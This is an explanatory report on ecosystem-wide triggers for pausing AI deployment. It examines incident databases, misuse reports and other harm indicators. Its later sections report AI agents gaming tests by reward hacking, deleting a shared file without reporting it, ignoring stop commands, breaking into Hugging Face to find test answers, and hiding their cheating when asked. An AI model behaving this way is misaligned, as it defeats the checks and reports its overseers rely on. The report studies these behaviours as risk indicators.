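# Pausing AI deployment when harm across many systems passes a threshold

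## What an aggregate trigger is

In AI governance, an aggregate trigger, also called an ecosystem-wide tripwire, is a rule that calls for a pause or restriction when harm measured across many AI systems passes a set level. The harm might be fraud, stolen data or bad medical advice, and the total includes harm from every system in the group, whichever company built it. A model's score on its own safety tests doesn't affect whether the trigger is met.

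Most limits on AI today apply to a single model. A capability threshold, for example, is a level of ability, found by testing, at which a model's developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, has several. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines one of them, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model crosses it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also crosses it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

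On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks, and that it now judged the new safeguards good enough for release. None of these decisions depended on anyone having been harmed through Astra.

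AI has no real aggregate trigger to compare with that case, so this example is invented. Fifty AI assistants are on sale in a country, and their makers must report serious incidents to a regulator. If the monthly total across all fifty goes above 150, nobody may release a new assistant until the total falls back to 150 or below.

A capability threshold can stop a model before it does any damage, but only if the testers guessed right about which abilities are dangerous and their tests measured them. An aggregate trigger doesn't depend on that guess, because it counts harm that has already happened. For the same reason, it can't prevent a catastrophe that comes without smaller harms before it.

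### The working parts

Both kinds of rule need the same six parts.

| Part | Capability threshold (Astra) | Aggregate trigger (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | Results on hacking benchmarks and in expert assessments | Serious incidents per month, all 50 assistants together |
| Data collection | OpenAI tests its own model | Every provider reports to a regulator |
| Threshold | A written description of "Critical" ability | 150 incidents a month |
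| Decision | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The regulator |
| Pause | Parts of Astra's development and release | New releases by every provider |
| Restart | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient | The total stays below 150 for three months |

An indicator is a quantity tracked over time as a sign of harm. The indicator in the invented rule is the number of incidents, which are events in which an AI system's use or failure contributed to actual harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an AI agent starts deleting a hospital's records and a technician stops it in time. Some harms are neither incidents nor near misses. If millions of people slowly come to rely on chatbots for company and end up lonelier, no single event marks the start or end of the harm. This kind of harm is a standing condition, which a count of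 incidents will miss.

Harm counts also need to be divided by exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The result is the harm rate. Two hundred incidents in a month is a rate of 2 per million users if the systems have 100 million users, and 0.5 per million if they have 400 million.

Collecting the data requires competing companies to report harm in comparable terms. If one provider reports every attempted scam and another reports only proven losses, the sum means very little.

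The threshold has to be set relative to a baseline, the level of the indicator expected when nothing unusual is happening. If the threshold is too close to the baseline, there will be false alarms, where the indicator crosses the threshold although the underlying harm has not risen. A new complaints hotline could cause one because more victims would report harm.

Triggers differ in whether anyone has to make a decision once the threshold is passed. With an automatic trigger, the consequence follows without a further decision, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall in prices. Under guided discretion, an authority must decide what to do when a published indicator passes the threshold, and must explain its decision.

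A deployment pause is a temporary stop to releasing or running AI systems, or to some of their functions. It is different from a pause in training, and much of what OpenAI held back in August 2026 was training. A deployment pause cannot fully cover open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) are public. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer cannot switch it off.

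People drafting such a rule can easily forget the restart condition. Without it, a temporary stop has no end date and no agreed way to end.

### How a total can matter when no single system does

Suppose the regulator also limits each of the fifty assistants to 10 serious incidents a month, and each causes 4. Every provider is well within its limit, but the total is 50 × 4 = 200 serious incidents, a third more than the aggregate rule allows. The individual limits alone would permit up to 50 × 10 = 500.

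Tightening the individual limit caps the total only if the number of assistants doesn't grow. With fifty assistants and a limit of 3 incidents each, the total cannot exceed 150. If another fifty come onto the market and all hundred cause 3 incidents each, the total is 300, and again nobody has broken a rule.

An aggregate trigger can also miss one plainly dangerous product. If one assistant causes 40 incidents and the other 49 cause one each, the total is 89, far below the limit of 150. A regulator would therefore want a limit on each product as well as on the total.

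Harm spread thinly over many systems is therefore one reason to monitor them together. A second is that misuse moves between providers. A fraud ring that one company bans can open accounts with a rival the same day. The first company's figures improve, the rival's get slightly worse, and only someone who adds them up can tell that fraud has not fallen. A third is that several models may share a flaw. Developers train on similar data with similar methods, and many products run on the same underlying model, so one way to bypass safeguards may work on a dozen assistants at once while each provider logs only a handful of odd failures.

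Of these reasons, a shared flaw makes the best case for a pause, because stopping the affected models stops the harm and engineers have something specific to repair. When misuse moves between providers, companies first need to warn each other about the accounts they ban. A freeze on new releases would do little to stop criminals who can do what they want with older models. When harm is thinly spread, no provider has an obvious defect to fix, so it is hard to say what would have to change before a restart.

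A regulator supervising one firm checks whether its systems and controls meet the applicable standard, and any penalty falls on that firm. When supervising a sector, the regulator checks whether all the firms together cause more harm than the public should bear. This can happen even when every firm complies, so the remedy may fall on firms that broke no rule.

### Two earlier proposals

In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed how developers of the most capable models should respond if one of them discovered a dangerous ability in its model. Developers would test their models for such abilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop training it, not deploy it or similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and publish no related research. Other developers, once notified, would do the same with their own similar models. During the pause,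 the developer would contain the failed model, study it and make it safer. Work would resume only once the model met certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. The loosest was voluntary and relied on public pressure. In the next, developers agreed among themselves to pause, and in another they all submitted to a single auditor. The strictest made testing and pausing a legal duty. They left open how bad a result should count as a failure and how alike two models must be to count as similar. Antitrust law was the obstacle that worried them most, and rivals who agree to hold back products do look a lot like a cartel.

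The response was already collective in 2023, since one failure would stop similar models everywhere, but the trigger was still a single model failing its own tests.

The word "tripwire" got a fuller treatment in December 2024 from Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. A tripwire capability is an ability that could pose serious catastrophic risks and would therefore trigger the need for strong, possibly costly protections. If the protections are not ready, the company delays deployment or development. Karnofsky sketched six candidates:

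- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state programme of moderate means to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of such a state programme
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
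- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself

Karnofsky set a high bar for inclusion, looking for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion, even after society had reacted to early signs. AI-assisted fraud falls below that bar because, as Karnofsky reasons, the first cases might lead banks to spend more on detection, some of it using AI, before the losses grew too large. If that is right, fraud is also a weak case for an aggregate trigger, because banks would adapt without one. But if banks adapt slowly, a running total of losses would reveal it, while a capability tripwire would not.

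### What companies have committed to

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to have a fairly unconditional commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote that policy in February 2026. The latest version, 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

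Under the policy, the company now promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or that are dramatically accelerating AI progress.

In one situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Outside these two situations, it "would strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the choice with the company.

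Anthropic explained the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on many developers, so from society's point of view "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and a careful firm that stops alone may leave careless ones to set the pace. The same premise can instead support an aggregate trigger, which measures risk across the whole ecosystem and stops everyone together.

One provision of the policy comes fairly close to this. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk industry-wide, but goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, its risk report must include an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. The provision doesn't set a numerical threshold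 or require a pause.

OpenAI's commitment is more conventional. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. However, Fortune (2025) reported that the update left open the possibility of releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

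OpenAI is revising that framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company no longer thought it fitted the systems it was building. One cause was the Astra finding, and the other was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework in progress. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the break-in. That pause followed an actual incident instead of a test score, but it was a single incident at one company, which chose its own response.

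The best guide to the rest of the industry is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria before Anthropic rewrote its own. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies qualified steps such as pausing development with "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final say. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, but an aggregate trigger requires a numerical limit on acceptable risk that covers all companies together.

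### What exists today

No known law in force in December 2026 pauses AI deployment when harm across many systems passes a numerical threshold. Existing rules are narrower. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. Both arrangements depend on what each firm has written about its own models.

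Proposals from 2026 would go further, some by giving governments emergency powers. In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out another approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation that covers risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development generally. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so his plan is to slow it down.

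Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) put the length at six weeks, with a possible extension in January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described the step as a delay in training, which would not be a deployment pause. On either account, Anthropic was acting on its own view of its readiness, and the restart depends on whether it is satisfied with its progress.

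## Incidents, misuse reports and software vulnerabilities as indicators

The hypothetical rule for fifty assistants assumes that every provider reports its serious incidents to a regulator. Anyone who wanted an aggregate trigger today would have to build it from existing figures that were not designed to trigger a pause, such as news-based incident databases, AI companies' misuse reports, crime statistics and records of software flaws.

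### Two incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit catalogue that opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and editors give each accepted incident a numbered ID. Its scope is deliberately broad, and the examples on its site include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that causes a market crash. The database held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. By the end of July 2026, the IDs had reached 1618.

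The other main source is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how it works. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on the roughly 1,000 events that involve AI. A small language model removes events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of the articles' labels differ from the event's label, the event's label changes. Another model writes the summary and merges the event with an earlier entry if the two match. All this happens within one to four days of the event.

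The OECD's monitor is far bigger than the AI Incident Database. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries dated from 10 November 2026, and about 19,660 by 5 December, a rise of 725 in 25 days, or 29 a day. The methodology page gives both 10 and 30 a day as the average. At 29 a day, the monitor adds as many entries in about five days as the AI Incident Database added from May to July.

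Hazards explain part of the gap. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, a much broader category than near misses. The entries for 5 December include a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI, and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up to prepare for AI code-breaking. Nothing had gone wrong in either case. The monitor also contains duplicates, such as a fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors blamed partly on AI and which appears twice on 4 December under different titles. Entries classed as incidents need checking too, since one is a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the victim lost any money.

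Human editors avoid some of these mistakes, but their counts depend on where they search. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covered 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. The next two editions covered 108 and 109, and the edition for May to July 2026 covered 148. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading such changes as changes in harm. Reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election had led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards, and at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo.

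A trigger set at a 30% quarterly rise in new incidents would fire on the increase from 109 to 148, which is 36%. Without the 15 Kosovo cases, the increase would be 22%, too small to fire it. Targeted searches of Balkan media had also added missed cases to the previous quarter's count, so the baseline is unreliable too.

The delay in reporting is just as uneven. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 and an earthquake warning failure from February 2023. If a regulator sorted incidents by the date they happened, the most recent months would always look safer than they were, and their counts would keep rising for years as late reports arrived.

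Annual totals at least smooth out the effects of the editors' projects. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. TechRound reported 346 incidents for all of 2025, with deepfakes the largest group. Neither database records the number of users or hours of use, the obvious denominators for an incident rate. The OECD does compare its entries with all AI news, and incidents have recently become a smaller share of that news. This comparison adjusts for how much the press writes about AI, but not for how much people use it.

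Both databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted its entries into 14 themes and found that the share of coverage was rising for some, falling for others and fluctuating for the rest. Harm related to a theme may continue at the same level after the news stops covering it.

### Six kinds of harm in one total

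Adding incidents together makes sense only if they are reasonably alike. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) sorted cases from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about and identified six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Harm by design | Developers build apps that make fake nude images of real people |
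| Misuse | State-backed hackers use ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failures | Faulty facial recognition leads police to arrest the wrong person |
| Failures of human oversight | Staff accept a voice-matching program's flawed findings of exam cheating, and the UK cancels thousands of visas |
| Integration harm | Starbucks' scheduling software works as intended but gives staff erratic hours at short notice |

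A freeze on new AI assistants would not help the Starbucks staff or the people who lost their visas. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and many of the cases involve simple systems built for one purpose. This favours counting harm directly, since tests of frontier models would miss these systems. But the total could then pass its threshold because of products that the pause doesn't cover.

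In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but there was too little information about the AI system to tell which. The difference matters for a pause because a provider can act when criminals misuse its commercial model, but stopping that model won't affect criminals who built their own tool.

Incidents also differ in size, but each adds one to the total. In one incident from the latest batch, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. In another, a moderation system at Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. A usable indicator would have to count people harmed or money lost, or at least leave out minor cases. It would still miss ongoing conditions, such as pupils' overreliance on AI.

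### Misuse reports, account bans and crime statistics

AI companies can see misuse that the press never reports. Several publish threat reports describing how particular criminals or governments used their models. Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, have reported on hackers backed by North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. These reports help readers learn what attackers do, but the companies select which cases to include. If one report describes ten operations and the next describes twenty, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators.

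Account bans are easier to turn into a rate, because a company can divide them by its active accounts. Companies can also count bans daily, although the public usually has to wait for a periodic report. But the number of bans depends on enforcement as well as misuse. It rises when detection improves, or when one gang opens fifty accounts and loses them all. A faulty filter like Discord's could add thousands overnight. A provider that stopped looking for misuse would ban few accounts, even if misuse continued. Bans also leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

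Official fraud and cybercrime statistics don't depend on AI companies. They count complaints, victims or losses, which a regulator can divide by population or by the number of payments. But victims often can't tell whether a caller's voice was cloned or a message was written by a machine, so estimates of the share involving AI are largely guesswork. One entry in the OECD monitor cites an estimate that fraud using voice cloning and synthetic video costs Brazil's economy up to R$57.8 billion a year, but it is hard to know how much of that would have been lost without these tools.

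Crime statistics are also slow. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes its annual totals the following spring, so a surge in January can take more than a year to appear. The totals also miss the many victims who never file a complaint. Still, these statistics are a valuable check on the other figures. If companies report far more AI-assisted fraud while total fraud losses stay flat, criminals may be switching to AI from other methods.

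### Signs of distress among users

Another option is to measure how common a worrying kind of conversation is. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In an initial analysis, the company estimated the size of three overlapping groups among users active in a given week. Around 0.07% show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

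Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, 0.07% of users is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

ChatGPT did not necessarily harm all of these people. Some would have been ill without it, and some may have got good advice from it. The rate also depends on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages.

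Rare events are also hard to detect accurately, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 100 out of a million messages contain real signs of psychosis, and the detector catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages, that adds about 1,000 false positives, for about 1,090 flags in all. If an update raised the false-positive rate to 0.2%, the indicator would nearly double, to about 2,090 flags, with no change in users' health. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable with its October 2025 figures, which makes those figures a poor baseline for a trigger.

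The share of difficult mental health conversations in which the model answers badly would be closer to a harm rate. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut bad answers in these conversations by 65%. But it gave no absolute rate for ordinary use, so outsiders can't work out how many bad answers remained. Clinicians who rated responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise such an indicator could be.

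### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. Vulnerability density is the number of these flaws per unit of code, such as a thousand lines, or per deployed system. The count per deployed system comes closer to measuring the public's exposure than the count per unit of code, which shows how well the programmers did their work.

The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 publicly disclosed software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, the French technology site Clubic reported that month. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

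A surge in recorded flaws can accompany an improvement in safety. For example, a program of a million lines might contain 500 flaws, of which its makers know about 50, giving a known density of 0.05 per thousand lines. If an AI tool finds another 100, the known density triples to 0.15. If engineers then repair all 150, 350 flaws remain and the program is safer than before, even though the indicator is at its peak. A trigger tied to the number of recorded flaws would count these discoveries toward a pause, even though they made the repairs possible.

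The number of exploited flaws is more informative, because somebody has used each of them in an attack. Even if the share of flaws exploited has stayed at 1.4%, that number has at least doubled, from fewer than 700 for 2025 to about 1,400 out of 100,000 flaws. It may rise further, since attackers can start using a flaw long after its publication. However, a flaw used against a single company counts the same as one used against thousands, and attacks that nobody notices aren't counted.

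Unpatched software flaws give an earlier warning than incident or misuse reports. If AI finds flaws faster than engineers can repair them, the backlog grows, and attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws. The most useful measure would count serious flaws still open after, say, 90 days and weight each by the number of systems still running the faulty software. A rising backlog wouldn't clearly justify a pause, because defenders would lose the AI tools that help them catch up.

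These figures cover all kinds of software, and most of the flaws have nothing to do with AI products, so flaws in AI systems need a separate count. Hoffmann's examples include weaknesses in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that would have let attackers alter its answers or leak a developer's data. Most of the attacks on AI systems in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments and hurt nobody.

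Counting unpatched flaws works less well for AI models, because an effective patch may not exist. If people can talk a model out of its safeguards, there is no single faulty line of code to replace. It is easier to measure how often attacks succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, includes a competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which participants tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. These rates have a clear denominator, the number of attempts, which most incident data lack.

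### Early and late indicators

A trigger is meant to limit deaths and financial losses, but these are late indicators. In May 2023 a patient had a stroke during sinus surgery, and the allegation that an AI-enabled navigation system had contributed to it entered the AI Incident Database three years later. The cause is also often disputed, especially after a suicide or a shooting in which someone had used a chatbot.

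Near misses are far more common than severe incidents. In February 2026 an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta despite commands to stop. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from programmers' forums, and used a language model to sort them. About 41% involved no real damage and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who post on such forums aren't typical users. But because mild cases far outnumber severe ones, a change in agents' behaviour might show up in these reports well before it led to losses.

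Test results can come even earlier, on the day a model is released. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking shortcuts that satisfy the check without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space but deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

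According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least among the 20 models, at 0.8%. Cheating rates were 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

Turning these scores into an aggregate indicator requires usage figures. The simple average of the best and worst models' scores is 31.8%. If the best model handles 90% of all tasks and the worst handles the rest, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 62.8% = 7.0%. If the shares are reversed, the same test scores give a weighted rate of 56.6%.

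The argument for treating cheating as an early warning is that it "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher", a phrase quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Some evidence supports this. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a test. Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

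It is much less certain how well the scores carry over to real use. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The choice of tasks may therefore greatly affect the result.

Agents also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if they had seen the cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate cheating when thousands work together.

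For now, a rising cheating rate is a good reason to investigate but a weak reason to stop deployment, because nobody knows how much more real harm to expect when the rate rises by a percentage point.

### The indicators compared

| Indicator | What it counts | Possible denominator | Delay | What it misses | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Reported harms and near misses | Users or hours of use | Days to years | Unreported harm, standing conditions | 148 new IDs, May–July 2026 |
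| OECD monitor | News events about actual or possible harm | All AI news events | 1–4 days | Harm the press ignores | About 19,660 entries by 5 December 2026 |
| Account bans | Accounts closed for misuse | Active accounts | Days inside the company, longer for the public | Undetected misuse, open-weight models | No common figure across companies |
| Fraud and cybercrime statistics | Complaints and losses | Population or payments | Months to over a year | Unreported crime, whether AI was involved | Brazil: up to R$57.8 billion a year (estimate) |
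| Signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users with possible signs | Weekly users or messages | Depends on when OpenAI publishes | Whether ChatGPT caused harm | 0.07% of weekly users, October 2025 |
| Recorded software flaws | Publicly known flaws | Lines of code or deployed systems | Often weeks or months | Flaws nobody has found | Over 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November |
| Exploited flaws | Flaws used in attacks | Recorded flaws | Days to years | Unnoticed attacks, number of victims | About 1.4% of recorded flaws |
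| User reports of misbehaving agents | Near misses and actual harm | Agent tasks | Days to months | Users who don't post | 3,607 reports, 3.4% of them severe |
| Cheating rate | Test runs in which an agent cheats | All test runs | Days after release | Real use, groups of agents | 0.8% to 62.8%, December 2026 |
| Deaths linked to AI | Deaths in which AI may have played a part | Users | Months to years | Cases where nobody suspects AI | No reliable total |

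## Why rising counts need not mean rising risk

When an indicator goes up, AI may have become more dangerous, people may be using it more, or more of the harm may be reaching the records. A recorded count combines all three:

count = harm rate × exposure × share reported

Suppose AI assistants have 100 million users and cause 2 serious incidents per million users each month, and one incident in four is recorded in a database. The database then gains 2 × 100 × 0.25 = 50 incidents a month. That count can double in several ways.

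| What changes | Incidents per million users | Users (millions) | Share reported | Actual incidents | Recorded count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 2 | 100 | 25% | 200 | 50 |
| Assistants become more dangerous | 4 | 100 | 25% | 400 | 100 |
| More people use them | 2 | 200 | 25% | 400 | 100 |
| Victims report more | 2 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Assistants become safer, but use quadruples | 1 | 400 | 25% | 400 | 100 |

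The risk to each user rises in only one of these cases, and if only reporting increases, no more people are hurt than before. The count can also stay flat while risk rises. If the harm rate doubles while the share of harms reported halves, the database still gains 50 incidents a month.

If the share of harm that gets reported stays the same, it matters little that the share is low. Dividing this year's count by last year's gives the growth in actual harm, even if nobody knows the share. Dividing that by the growth in exposure gives the change in the harm rate. These calculations become unreliable if the share changes.

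### How fast use has grown

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use from 2023 to 2025. Its incident index, which averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, rose 3.8-fold. Its usage index, which averages user numbers, messages, business spending and tokens (the fragments of text that models process), rose 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

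The direction of this result is fairly solid. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two of the data series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the database and the lawsuits, so it relied only on company figures, which include hardly any data for 2023.

The size of the fall is much less certain. Business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, and database incidents per dollar of that spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 rate. OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1 times in a year while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so actions per message fell by only about an eighth. That was the only comparison with incidents and usage from the same company.

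Tokens are a particularly weak measure of exposure, since newer models may use many more of them to answer one question. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If so, reduced reporting explains part of the 80% fall.

### How the share reported changes

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record. The record has to reach someone who reports it, a database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of cases pass each filter, about 12% get through all six. If that rate rises to 80%, about 26% do, so the count more than doubles with no change in harm.

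Sudden, dramatic events pass these filters most easily. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, acknowledges this bias in its own data.

Compulsory reporting helps, but regulators can change what companies must report. Companies that run self-driving vehicles in the United States have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. A notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, narrowed the reporting rules, partly by adding a minimum level of property damage for less severe crashes. NHTSA says the change took effect on 16 June 2025, partway through the second year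 of the comparison.

If the rate had stayed at 9.4, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025, and the new rules would have had to keep some 740 of them out of the count in half a year. That seems too many, so self-driving vehicles probably did get safer per mile. It is hard to say how much safer, because the mileage is also an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues scaled it up from figures announced by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. The 2025 rate could be anywhere from about 4.4 to 7.5, depending on which estimate is right.

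### Correcting for delay and media attention

Epidemiologists correct for late reports by nowcasting, which means dividing the latest count by the share of cases normally reported by that point. If 20% of incidents enter a database within a month and the database holds 8 from last month, the estimated total for that month is 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two kinds of incident in the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars and 17 days for deepfakes (AI-made fake images, video or audio) from 2021 onwards. They adjusted the last six months of the car figures and the last four months of the deepfake figures, multiplying the newest month's deepfake figure by up to five.

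A fivefold correction also multiplies any errors in the count by five. If one of the 8 incidents is a duplicate, the estimate drops from 40 to 35. The method also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, and an editorial project like Atherton's search for Kosovo cases can make that assumption wrong. A regulator could wait four months, by which time the database has 97.7% of deepfake incidents, but then any pause would come four months late.

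To correct for media attention, Abraham and colleagues used the number of Google searches for "deepfake". Their model predicts each month's incidents from the date, the exposure and the level of search interest. A rise of about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale went with 88% more recorded incidents. The evidence for this link is weak, because chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in eight. People may also search for deepfakes more because deepfakes are doing more damage, in which case the correction would hide some of the harm that a regulator is looking for.

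### A test against compulsory records

California offers a rare chance to check figures based on media reports. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They give the study period as 85 months, but their dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

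The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no such relationship. Allowing for a two-month reporting lag raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

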